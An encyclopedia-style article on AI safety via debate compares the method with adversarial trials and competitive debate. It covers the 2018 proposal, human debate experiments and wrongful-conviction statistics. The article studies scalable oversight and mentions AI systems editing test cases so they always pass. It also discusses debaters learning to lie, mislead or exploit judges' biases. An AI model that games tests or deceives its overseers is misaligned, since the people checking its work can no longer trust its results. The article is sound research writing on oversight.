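# Courtroom and debate-tournament precedents in arguments for AI safety via debate

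## How AI debate, adversarial trials and competitive debate work

AI safety via debate, or AI debate, is a training method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. They hoped that a system trained to win such arguments would learn to tell the truth, because lies would be harder to defend. Courts and debating societies have long held similar contests. In an adversarial trial, opposing parties gather and present the evidence and a neutral judge or jury decides. In competitive debate, which schools and universities hold as tournaments, organisers assign speakers their sides and a judge picks the winner. Proponents of AI debate have cited both practices as precedents, while critics have cited them as warnings.

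### The debate game

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgement. People rate or compare outputs, and training pushes the system towards the kind they rated highly. Irving and colleagues described how this stops working as tasks get harder and people can no longer tell a good output from a bad one. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. There are other tasks they cannot perform but can recognise when done well. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but they can see whether it managed one. On still harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so someone has to point it out. That objection may have a flaw of its own, which someone else has to point out. Debate continues this exchange of objections and replies until the judge has enough information to decide.

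Researchers now call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) defines as supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) separates the problem into two parts. If people want a model to compute something they cannot compute themselves, they need a way to train it to do so and a way to check that the trained model does. The second part is already difficult in ordinary programming. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the test cases so that they always pass and leave the actual problem unsolved, which would look like success to anyone who checked only the test results.

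The 2018 game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater's reward depends on winning. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses.

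The judge needs an instruction about what counts as winning, and Irving and colleagues suggested "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." But no one in the game has an answer key to check the verdict against. The reward depends only on the verdict, so training favours honesty only if honest statements tend to win.

The system needs to debate only during training. Once in use, it can stop after step two and just give its answer. To save human time, a second model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates. If the question is about something too large for a person to take in, such as a huge astronomical image or a long document, the debaters can reveal small pieces of it as they argue. Those pieces have to be genuine, because two debaters cannot usefully argue about, for example, whether a coin landed heads if no one ever shows the coin.

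The debaters learn by self-play, in which a system trains by competing against copies of itself. Programs for Go and chess reached superhuman strength this way. Self-play supplies opponents of suitable difficulty without anyone having to design them. At the start, a debater that argues at random only has to beat another that does the same. As either improves, the other faces a harder opponent and has to improve too.

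"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) bases its proposal on the central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the paper argues, then at equilibrium (where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone) both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each looking for details the other missed. The paper treats the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The proposal also depends on a separate hope, that training will reach such an equilibrium and stay there. Debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies for lack of practice, and then start losing to opponents who lie.

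#### The holiday example

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she resigns and Bob wins.

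The judge changed their mind twice in this exchange. Because a judge who feels sure can still be swayed, the game continues until one debater no longer expects that another statement could change the outcome. Alice also cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because she would be conceding that Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska, and she would lose.

This debate leaves out much, including beaches, flight times, the price, jet lag and the weather in each place at that time of year. All the possible points and replies form a tree. Each statement is a branching point, and each complete debate is a single path from the question to a last statement. If every statement allowed ten replies, a debate of six statements would have a million possible paths, and the judge would read only one of them.

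The judge can still learn something about the rest of the tree from one path, because the debaters chose it. At each turn Alice picked the reply she thought most likely to win, so she would have argued about heat instead of passports if she had thought that argument stronger. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Irving wrote with Amanda Askell for readers outside machine learning, also follows the argument about heat. Alice objects that Bali is too hot, and Bob answers that this judge would rather be too hot than too cold. She says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and he replies that it is January. She loses there too, arguably by more. Her defeat over the passport is therefore evidence that she would have lost whichever way the debate had gone, provided that she is good at predicting which lines of argument will win. If she overlooks a strong reply, her defeat is much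 weaker evidence about the rest of the tree.

Irving and colleagues compared judging an AI debate to watching a game of Go. An amateur could not work out the best opening move, because it depends on every possible continuation. But the amateur can learn something about the opening by watching two strong players finish one game and counting the score.

#### Consultancy

To test whether the opposing debater helps the judge, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single consultant tries to convince the judge of one answer, which is false in half of the rounds. The judge can question the consultant and decides when to stop. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge had as much text as in a two-person debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case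 of training on human ratings, in which a non-expert has to evaluate an expert who may be unreliable.

Later experiments added variants such as double consultancy, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes among its baselines. The judge reads one consultant's case for each answer, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. Because there are no rebuttals, any difference between double consultancy and debate measures how much the rebuttals matter. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts other researchers' tests of a version in which no one assigns the expert an answer.

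### Adversarial trials

Trials are usually adversarial in England, the United States and other countries whose law descends from English common law. In a criminal case the state accuses a defendant, and in a civil case one private party, the claimant or plaintiff, usually sues another. The parties investigate the case, not the court. Each side finds its own witnesses, hires its own experts and decides what to present, though rules oblige it to disclose some material to its opponent. In much of continental Europe, by contrast, a judge traditionally directs the inquiry and asks many of the questions.

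Lawyers usually speak for the parties, and each has an assigned side, a position the lawyer must defend whether or not it is true. A defence lawyer who knows the client is guilty may still insist that the prosecution prove its case, but no lawyer may knowingly present false evidence.

The side bringing the case goes first. After the opening statements, its advocate calls witnesses, who promise to tell the truth and can be prosecuted for lying, and asks them for their accounts. The opposing advocate then cross-examines each witness, asking hostile questions to expose mistakes, gaps, bias or dishonesty. These are often leading questions, which suggest their own answer ("You had not met the defendant before that night, had you?"). The defence may then call its own witnesses, who are questioned in the same way, and both advocates finish with closing speeches. If the case depends on a technical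 matter, such as the cause of a fire or a death, each side may call an expert, and the experts may contradict each other.

In a jury trial, the judge rules on which evidence the jurors may hear and explains the law to them. The jurors, who are ordinary citizens with no special training, decide what happened. They deliberate in private and normally give no reasons for their verdict. In a trial without a jury, the judge does both jobs.

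A court also needs a rule, called the standard of proof, for deciding cases when the evidence leaves room for doubt. A criminal court may convict only if the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An acquittal therefore means that the prosecution failed to meet this standard, and the jury may well have thought the defendant was probably guilty. In most civil cases, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The losing party can often appeal, but appeal courts mostly examine whether the trial followed the law and seldom hear the witnesses again.

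### Competitive debate

A tournament round also has assigned sides. In the United States, the National Speech & Debate Association's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026) requires every entry in its policy and Lincoln-Douglas events to debate both sides of the topic over the course of a tournament.

Three competitive debate formats matter most here. US policy debate sets two students against two over a proposed government policy, and both sides quote evidence heavily. Lincoln-Douglas debate is one against one, on a question of values, and takes about half as long. British Parliamentary debate, the format of the world university championships, has four teams of two people, with two teams on each side, and the judges rank all four teams.

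A policy round shows the general structure. The affirmative team supports a change and the negative team opposes it. Each of the four students gives an eight-minute constructive speech, which sets out arguments, and later a five-minute rebuttal, which defends those arguments and attacks the other team's. After every constructive speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. The affirmative speaks first and last because it has the burden of proof, "just like a prosecutor or plaintiff at a trial" (Smelko and Smelko, 2013, in the beginners' textbook *Debate 101*). In return, the negative gets a constructive speech and a rebuttal back to back, so the next affirmative speaker has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of argument.

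A dropped argument is one that the other team did not answer, and many judges treat it as conceded. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, written for one American tournament, tells judges to consider a dropped argument true even if they disagree with it, although the team that dropped it loses only that argument and can still win the round. In policy debate the consequences are often worse. Smelko and Smelko estimate that an affirmative team that leaves a solid, well-evidenced negative argument unanswered in its second speech will or should lose nine times in ten. NCFCA, a Christian league, is more lenient. Its *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs* (2025) advises judges that a team need not lose for ignoring a lesser argument when a more important one outweighs it.

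Spreading, a blend of "speed" and "reading", exploits the same shortage of time. Debaters who spread speak very fast to fit in more arguments than the other team can answer, and some students reach about 300 words a minute. Smelko and Smelko observed that delivery at the highest level of American policy debate can be so fast that it is almost impossible to follow by ear, and that teams hand their pages to their opponents so they can read along.

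British Parliamentary rounds leave less room for this. Teams learn the topic, or motion, only fifteen minutes before they begin. Each speaker has seven minutes, and opponents may ask to interrupt briefly. The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) asks judges to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who is open-minded and well informed about public affairs but has no specialist knowledge. An argument cannot persuade such a judge if jargon or speed makes it impossible to understand. Unanswered arguments keep their force, but judges weigh them against everything else in the round. The winning team earns three points and the others earn two, one and none, and the totals determine which teams reach the knockout stage.

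Organisers generally choose motions that reasonable people could argue either way. In its guide for a schools' competition, the Oxford Union tells entrants that a motion has no "correct" answer.

| | AI debate | Adversarial trial | Competitive debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the side argued** | Each debater chooses its answer in the 2018 game; experimenters often assign one | The parties' dispute sets the sides; advocates argue for their clients | Usually the organisers |
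| **Who judges** | A person who knows less than the debaters, or a model standing in for one | A judge or jury | One judge or a panel, told to set personal views aside |
| **What the winner gains** | Reward during training | An acquittal or conviction, or a civil judgment such as damages | A win or ranking points |
| **What can be checked** | The last disputed statement, and any genuine piece of the source material that a debater reveals | Documents and physical evidence; testimony, through cross-examination | Quotations and their sources; usually not the motion itself |

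## What proponents claimed from courts and debate competitions

Someone who compares AI debate with trials or tournaments may be making any of four claims:

- The feasibility claim is that human precedents show lay judges can decide disputes between experts.
- The truth-advantage claim is that human precedents show the honest side tends to win.
- The design claim is that rules developed for trials or tournaments can improve AI debate.
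- The warning claim is that human precedents show how AI debate will fail.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Juries regularly choose between rival engineers or doctors, so lay people can evidently reach a verdict on a technical dispute, but this doesn't show how often the verdict is right. Someone could also think that courts often get such disputes wrong and still want to copy some of their rules.

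### The comparison in the 2018 paper

Irving, Christiano and Amodei discuss human precedent in a short subsection headed "No one is forced to lie". Most of it explains how AI debate would differ from trials and tournaments, and only the last three sentences favour the comparison. In those sentences, the researchers call adversarial debates between people "a useful analogy" and point out that in legal argument, experts explain details to judges or juries with no knowledge of the field. They add that a better understanding of when such arguments reach the truth would help people design AI debates.

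The remark about experts and juries is a thin feasibility claim because it includes no estimate of how often juries get such disputes right. The remark about design is a research proposal based on the assumption that legal arguments sometimes fail to reach the truth. Irving and colleagues gave no source for their remarks about trials. They cited a 2016 episode of the American radio show Radiolab for their one factual statement about tournaments.

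The first difference Irving and colleagues described is that AI debaters, unlike lawyers and tournament speakers, choose their own side, so no debater is rewarded specifically for fooling the judge. They welcomed this because they did not want to train AI systems explicitly to deceive, and because they could not define in advance what fooling a person means.

A debater loses this freedom once it has given its answer. If it picked a false answer, whether by mistake or because it expected the judge to like it, it is in much the same position as a lawyer with a bad case, since it can win only by defending that answer.

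Irving and colleagues also reintroduced assigned sides for their experiments, making one debater honest and the other a liar. People often prefer to tell the truth, and a debate between two honest people would reveal little about whether lies can win. They reasoned that if the honest debater could beat any liar, honesty would be the best strategy and a well-trained system would adopt it. Because the sides were assigned, the experiments resemble a trial more closely than the proposed training method does.

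### Twenty claims and twelve answers

The second difference is that competitive debaters, as Irving and colleagues noted, suffer if they fail to respond to everything the other team argued. In AI debate, the researchers wanted it to be enough to expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent had made.

If a debater makes 20 claims and the opponent has time to answer only 12, a tournament judge who treats dropped arguments as conceded will count the other eight as true. Those eight may win the round even if the opponent refuted the other 12, so debaters have an incentive to make more claims than anyone can answer. Under the rule that Irving and colleagues proposed, the opponent can ignore 19 of the claims and spend all its time on the weakest. If it convinces the judge that this claim is false, the debater who made it loses, so each extra claim gives the opponent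 another claim to attack.

In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving imagined two AI systems that each write a book of about 300 pages on ethics, then debate which book is better. If one book has a malicious argument buried in the middle, the other debater wins by pointing to it, without having to go through the whole book page by page. A debater that expects this has a reason to leave such arguments out.

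The rule also lets a short debate stand in for a long one. The judge hears only one of a huge number of lines of argument, and can draw a conclusion about the rest only if losing on that line means losing the debate. If a debater could lose the disputed point and still win on the other 19 points, the judge would have to hear about all 20.

Mathematical proofs suit this rule well, because one false step invalidates the proof. Irving and colleagues imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is a step on page 1,729. The debaters then argue about that step until they reach an inference simple enough for the judge to check. If Bob shows that the step is sound, Alice cannot point to another page, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

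An honest debater does less well when it relies on many separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each of its 20 claims has a 98% chance of being sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.67. An opponent who could find and prove any flaw would therefore win about one time in three, even though the honest debater's answer was right and nearly all its evidence was good. With only five claims, the honest debater would win about 90% of the time. So the rule that discourages padding also discourages giving the judge all the relevant evidence.

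Irving and colleagues saw this problem and suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. A debater who puts each of 20 claims at 98% expects 0.4 errors on average, so a single error should not surprise the judge or decide the debate. The opponent would have to argue that the mistaken claim had deserved a lower confidence, say 60%, which is harder for a judge to assess than whether a claim is false. Irving and colleagues warned that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge, and they wanted experiments before anyone relied on such debates.

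The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, suggested that repetition would also help, since AI systems, unlike human debaters, can rerun a round hundreds of times. A debater who wins two debates in three would almost certainly win most of a hundred. This works only if the mistakes vary from one debate to the next, because an opponent can exploit the same false belief every time if the debater always holds it.

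Judges may also find the single-flaw rule unnatural. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. Irving and colleagues expected that judges might need explicit instructions to give Alice the win.

### The game of Go

Irving and colleagues relied much more on the game of Go than on any human argument. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Irving traced the idea of debate partly to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He had been thinking about amplification, a method devised by Christiano in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the process repeats. He had also considered training one system to explain an answer, another to explain the explanation, and so on, but saw no end to the chain of explanations.

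AlphaGo became very strong at Go by searching through possible continuations, both in training and during games. Irving realised that one system could look for flaws in an answer while another looked for flaws in the first system's criticisms. That would make the process a two-player game, and machine learning already worked well on those.

Askell used the same comparison in a 2018 talk, describing a tree of possible debates much like the tree of possible Go games. She also said that AI debate is "quite dissimilar from a lot of human debates". In conversation, people often change their answers or learn something from each other and bring it back into the discussion. AI debaters would instead look for whichever reason the judge finds decisive. In this respect, AI debate is more like a trial or a tournament round than a conversation.

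Unlike a trial, a game of Go ends with a score that an amateur can count and nobody can reasonably dispute. Charlie Steiner based an objection on this difference in a reply to Ngo, arguing that everyone knows Go's rules and scoring, and that people need a computer's help only because there are so many possible moves. Judging a moral argument requires people to recognise good arguments when they see them, and a search for winning arguments will find any weaknesses in their judgement. No move in Go can rearrange the board so that the opponent can never win, but an argument might do something similar to a judge.

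The Go comparison helps explain how one line of argument can carry information about many others, but it assumes a reliable judge. Human precedent could matter most on the question of the judge's reliability, because courts and tournaments at least have human judges who listen to skilled people trying to persuade them.

### People in the place of AI debaters

Irving and Askell wanted to study such judges by experiment. When they wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, AI systems could not yet hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so they proposed having people play both debaters and the judge. The experiments would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a particular kind of question and a particular judge. Testing random pairs of people would not be enough, because practised debaters might learn lies that beginners would never think of. They therefore suggested letting debaters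 train against each other and keeping the ones who won most often.

For realistic questions, proponents suggested using two experts and a lay judge. The experts would first agree on the true answer. A coin flip would then decide which of them had to lie, as Irving described it to the Future of Life Institute.

Irving and Askell expected most experts to be bad at arguing dishonestly. Scientists, for example, practise telling the truth and may never have learned to build a misleading but consistent story. An honest win against such an opponent would prove little, since an AI system might lie far more fluently. Irving and Askell named law, politics and philosophy as possible exceptions. Their essay therefore mentions lawyers because they might make good liars in an experiment, and does not treat juries as evidence that good liars get caught.

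Irving and Askell listed nine things to look for in an experimental task, though they considered the eighth optional and the ninth an ideal. They did not apply the list to courts or tournaments, but it helps explain why ordinary verdicts are poor evidence about AI debate.

| What the task should have | Why it matters | Trials and tournament rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A known true answer | Experimenters need something to compare the verdict with | Courts rarely have one apart from the verdict; most motions have no correct answer |
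| A plausible false answer | Without one, the honest side wins however weak the judge | Usual in both |
| Debaters who know more than the judge | Otherwise the judge could simply ask direct questions | Usual when experts testify; varies in tournaments |
| A full argument too long for the debate | If one side can write out a complete proof, the exchange tests nothing | Usual in tournaments; trials can last for weeks |
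| Some facts the judge can check | The judge has to have something firm to go on | Documents, physical evidence and quotations |
| No "tells" | Tone of voice or hesitation may betray a human liar but not an AI system | Speakers and witnesses usually appear in person |
| Enough questions, judges and debaters | Small samples cannot separate many possible explanations | Many cases and rounds, but few with known answers |
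| Known biases | Experimenters can see whether debate reduces or amplifies them | Depends on the case or motion |
| Realism | Results should carry over to questions that matter | Trials settle real disputes; tournament rounds do not |

The most serious obstacle to measuring how often juries are right is that most cases have no independent record of what happened.

Irving and Askell admitted that no single task was likely to meet every item on the list. Their simplest task used a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the debaters could see. One debater told the truth about the photograph and the other lied. They could draw rectangles to show the judge where they were looking, and at the end each could reveal one pixel.

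In one example, the honest debater points to a dog's long, floppy ear, and the liar picks out part of the same ear that looks pointed, like a cat's. The honest debater then keeps asking what surrounds that part until the liar runs out of consistent replies and resigns. Honest players won most of the informal games. But Irving and Askell noticed that a judge could spoil the test by giving each player 15 seconds to list details, because people can list details of a real picture much faster than they can invent them.

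Proponents hoped that even imperfect experiments could show that one format was reliably better than another, and that this ranking would still hold for AI debaters. One early reader doubted that the ranking would hold, because advanced AI systems will probably have different strengths and weaknesses from people, so the best format for human debaters may not be the best for AI debaters. The objection applies at least as strongly to trials and tournaments, whose rules were developed for human speakers and audiences.

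### Two debates about computer science

Irving and Askell's essay also describes informal debates between experts at OpenAI, the closest parallel in these early writings to a courtroom dispute between expert witnesses. The first was about whether two classes of computational problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. Debaters could point to short pieces of mathematical definitions on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question directly. To avoid tells, they wrote a transcript with little input from the layperson in the room and gave it to several other lay judges.

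The liar persuaded even the layperson who had been present. Irving, the honest debater, explained in his Future of Life Institute interview that the judge had understandably misread how he framed the question. The judge said little, so Irving did not learn of the mistake and never corrected it. This made his case look harder to make than it was. Trial lawyers have a similar difficulty because they seldom find out what a juror has misunderstood.

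In the second debate, the experimenters let the judge ask questions throughout. The debate was about how fast quantum computers can solve Boolean satisfiability, the task of deciding whether some combination of inputs makes a logical circuit's output true. Red, the liar, claimed that a quantum computer could solve a problem with N variables in about N² steps. Blue answered that the number of steps probably grows exponentially. With 100 variables, N² is 10,000, while an exponential number could exceed a trillion.

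Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, which had to be genuine, and could lie about everything else. The debate was limited to 3,000 words. It covered several side issues before reaching the point that settled it, so the experimenters also published a shortened version without them.

The decisive argument was about a step in Red's supposed algorithm. Each possible state of a quantum computer has a number called an amplitude, and squaring the amplitude gives the probability of finding the computer in that state. Red's step took a small amount from one amplitude and added it to another. Blue used the Wikipedia quotation to establish that the probabilities must always add up to one, and showed that Red's step would break this rule.

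The principle is easy to check with simple numbers. Amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 give probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to one. Moving 0.1 from the first amplitude to the second makes both 0.7, and the probabilities then add up to only 0.98. Red replied that the computer would take a measurement after each step and rescale the amplitudes. Blue pointed out that the contradiction came before the measurement, and the debate then reached its limit.

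All the judges correctly chose Blue. Blue only had to reduce the dispute to something a layperson could follow, without explaining everything about quantum computing. But two debates on different questions cannot show that the judge's questions made the difference, and Irving and Askell presented the transcript as an illustration, not as data. In her talk, Askell said that people did seem to change their minds in the right direction, but that there were too few results to be sure.

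Letting the judge speak also has a drawback. The podcast's host, Lucas Perry, pointed out that debaters who know what the judge is thinking can exploit the judge's biases. Irving agreed, but still wanted debaters in experiments to know as much as possible about the judge. He argued that if debate is safe only when debaters know little about the judge, perhaps no one should use it with very strong AI systems.

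### Superforecasters and superjudges

Irving and Askell thought that debate might amplify the judge's existing abilities and weaknesses. A judge who is biased but willing to accept correction would become more accurate as debaters exposed the biases, while a judge who enjoys having biases confirmed would reward debaters for confirming them. There might then be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm. They called this an intuition and did not claim to know whether people are above the threshold.

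*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits them with the idea and repeats their call for experiments with human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) answers such calls by testing whether deliberately misleading rhetoric gives one side an advantage.

Irving and Askell looked to forecasting, rather than courts, for ideas about finding good judges. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had identified amateurs, known as superforecasters, who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. They stayed accurate for years, improved with careful practice and did better still in teams. Even brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' results one or two years later. Irving and Askell hoped that similar research could find or train "superjudges" for debate.

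Forecasting suits this purpose because researchers can eventually check predictions against what happened. They can score thousands of predictions, identify the best forecasters and see whether they stay the best. Courts learn much less about their jurors, because most jurors serve rarely and there is usually no known correct answer to check their verdicts against.

The word "jury" appears in the essay as part of the name of a mathematical result, Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem states that if judges decide independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge. If eleven judges were each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 75% of the time. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right only about 25% of the time.

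The theorem cannot show that real juries are accurate until someone measures how good and how independent the jurors are. Judges who all read the same misleading transcript may make the same mistake. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* has since proposed formats with more than one judge.

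### Which of the four claims proponents made

Of the four claims, Irving and colleagues drew the feasibility claim most directly from the courts, in their remark about experts and juries. They did not rely on it much. Elsewhere in the paper they said that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question, and Irving and Askell devoted their whole essay to arguing for finding out.

None of these proponents claimed that trials or tournaments show the honest side tends to win. Irving and colleagues claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but supported this with theory, image games and thought experiments. In one test, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that the steps from winning debates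 to a trustworthy AI system involved "large assumptions".

Ngo went further and denied that human debate is a good guide to the truth. In his rough history, people tried to make progress by debate for thousands of years but learned little outside mathematics until they also began testing predictions. He did find some encouragement in the theory of the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier that human reasoning developed largely through people trying to persuade each other. If they are right, reasoning that developed this way has still proved reliable enough for complex science. This argument is about human reasoning in general and provides no evidence that the honest side wins more often in court.

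Proponents as well as critics saw the failures of human debate as a warning about AI debate. Ngo had at first thought AI debate impractical because human debates so often fail to reach the truth. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021) that AI debate had at first seemed unpromising to her because political debate was so dismal.

An early reader of Irving and Askell's essay, a social scientist, noted that machine-learning systems can predict the outcomes of lawsuits, but that no one working on them would call that progress towards a friendly AI. A debater trained to win verdicts might likewise learn only to predict what judges will decide.

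Ngo and Barnes both came to think that they had given too much weight to the failures of human debates. Ngo argued that human debaters are not skilled enough for one line of argument to reveal much about all the others. He suggested that a fairer comparison would be a debate in which each side could consult a large team of experts before every statement. Barnes thought that people had never tried very hard to design debates that favour the truth. AI debaters would also allow rules that no human debate could have. For example, an experimenter can save a copy of a debater, let the debate continue, and then question the copy, which does not know what came later, to catch contradictions between the two accounts. Barnes expected such rules to work much better than letting two AI systems talk back and forth without particular rules, but she was still not confident that debate would work overall.

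These replies weaken the warning claim, but they also weaken the support that proponents draw from human debate. A proponent who dismisses bad verdicts because human debate differs so much from AI debate cannot then cite good verdicts as evidence for AI debate.

Barnes's explanation also fits political debate better than trials, since courts have spent centuries developing rules about evidence. *AI safety via debate* had only suggested studying legal arguments for ideas. *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law*, an online essay, explicitly proposes using rules of evidence to structure AI debates. In the discussion that followed, one side held that these rules have generally aimed at finding the truth. The other replied that a legal system has many purposes, and that the people who change its rules may be wrong about which evidence misleads.

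By 2025, the comparison with courts had dropped out of the main argument for debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an AI developer would have to show before relying on the method, without drawing on trials or tournaments. Irving co-wrote it with three other researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They reprinted the Go diagram from the 2018 paper and again used one game between strong players to explain what one debate can reveal. Buhl and colleagues list good human judgement as an assumption and propose to support it by running debates on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematical ones.

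## What wrongful convictions show about adversarial truth-finding

Serious criminal trials receive more care than an AI developer could give to each of thousands of training debates, yet some still send innocent people to prison. Both sides may spend months preparing, and American jurors must normally agree unanimously to convict. If trials go wrong even with someone's life at stake, a critic may ask why a judge reading a short transcript should do better, particularly when the debaters might be far more persuasive than any lawyer.

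This objection appears mostly in general form, in online writing about AI and law, without figures for how often courts err. A more specific version is that adversarial contests teach participants to mislead without lying. Lawyers face sanctions for lying to a court, so they learn to stress the true facts that help their client and let the jury draw the wrong conclusion. Training AI systems to win debates might teach them the same skill. To counter it, the opponent has to know which facts are missing and persuade the judge that they matter. Proponents hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, but that doesn't help when every stated fact is true.

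### Death sentences

Nobody can count wrongful convictions directly, because a court that knew a defendant was innocent would not have convicted. Most convictions also get little scrutiny afterwards. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 95% of felony convictions in the United States come from negotiated guilty pleas, in proceedings where no one presents any evidence. We can learn little about adversarial argument from those cases, because they didn't involve any.

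Death sentences get more scrutiny than most. Nearly all follow a jury trial, appeal courts review every one, and prisoners almost always have a lawyer for as long as they remain on death row. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences, but between 1989 and early 2012 they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations, which are official decisions that a convicted person is no longer legally responsible for the crime. Gross and colleagues reasoned that this much scrutiny may uncover a large share of the mistakes.

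American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004, and 117 of them, or 1.6%, were later exonerated in proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That percentage understates the rate of wrongful convictions. Exonerations took about ten years on average, and some of these prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two. More than a third of those sentenced had left death row but stayed in prison, usually for life. Once they no longer faced execution, lawyers and courts paid much less attention to their cases, and the rate of exoneration fell to about an eighth of its earlier level.

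Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study before their outcome is known. Here exoneration takes the place of death from the disease. For each period after conviction, the method compares the number of exonerations with the number of people still under threat of execution.

Suppose 1,000 people are on death row in one year and courts exonerate two of them. By the next year 800 remain, and courts exonerate four. A prisoner's chance of not being exonerated is 99.8% in the first year and 99.5% in the second. Multiplying the two gives 99.3%, so the estimated chance of exoneration over both years is 0.7%. Dividing the six exonerations by the original 1,000 prisoners gives 0.6%, because the 1,000 includes people who left death row before the second year. Over two decades, with thousands leaving death row, the gap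 becomes much larger.

Gross and colleagues estimated that 4.1% of people sentenced to death would be exonerated within 21.4 years if all of them stayed under threat of execution (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

The calculation assumes that people who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay. Gross and colleagues doubted this, because courts seem more likely to reduce a sentence when they have doubts about guilt, and more likely to let an execution go ahead when they have none. When they instead assumed that executed prisoners had no chance of exoneration and resentenced prisoners had twice the average chance, the estimate rose from 4.1% to 4.4%. If one exonerated prisoner in ten was guilty, the original estimate would fall to 3.7%. They considered 4.1% conservative, partly because it counts as guilty every innocent person who spent more than two decades on death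 row without proving their innocence.

The critics are therefore right that well-resourced trials convict innocent people, and not only in isolated cases. In 2006 Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027% by dividing the known exonerations, nearly all for murder or rape, by all felony convictions. Gross and colleagues called the claim "silly". They also warned against applying their own figure to other crimes, since police and prosecutors may pursue a killing on weaker evidence than they would accept for a burglary.

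### One thousand defendants

The 4.1% figure is the share of convictions that are wrong, which depends heavily on who comes to trial. It therefore doesn't measure how often judges or juries get cases wrong, whether it is used to condemn trials (one death sentence in 24 is a mistake) or to defend them (the other 23 are correct).

Imagine a court that convicts 80% of guilty defendants and 20% of innocent ones. If it tries 900 guilty people and 100 innocent ones, it convicts 720 of the guilty and 20 of the innocent, so only 2.7% of its convictions are wrong even though it convicts one in five innocent defendants. If it tries 500 guilty people and 500 innocent ones, it convicts 400 of the guilty and 100 of the innocent, so 20% of its convictions are wrong.

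| | 900 guilty, 100 innocent | 500 guilty, 500 innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people convicted | 720 | 400 |
| Innocent people convicted | 20 | 100 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 180 | 100 |
| Innocent people acquitted | 80 | 400 |
| **Share of convictions that are wrong** | **2.7%** | **20%** |
| **Share of all verdicts that are wrong** | **20%** | **20%** |

The court is equally good at telling guilty defendants from innocent ones in both columns. Its convictions look more reliable in the first because the police mostly arrested the right people. Even a court that ignored the evidence and convicted 80% of defendants at random would convict 720 guilty people and 80 innocent ones in the first column, so 90% of its convictions would be correct. A proponent of AI debate therefore cannot support the truth-advantage claim by pointing out that most convicted people are guilty. The claim depends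 on how often the defence wins when the defendant is innocent and how often the prosecution wins when the defendant is guilty.

The standard of proof also affects the figures. Criminal courts protect defendants' rights as well as seeking the truth, and they accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

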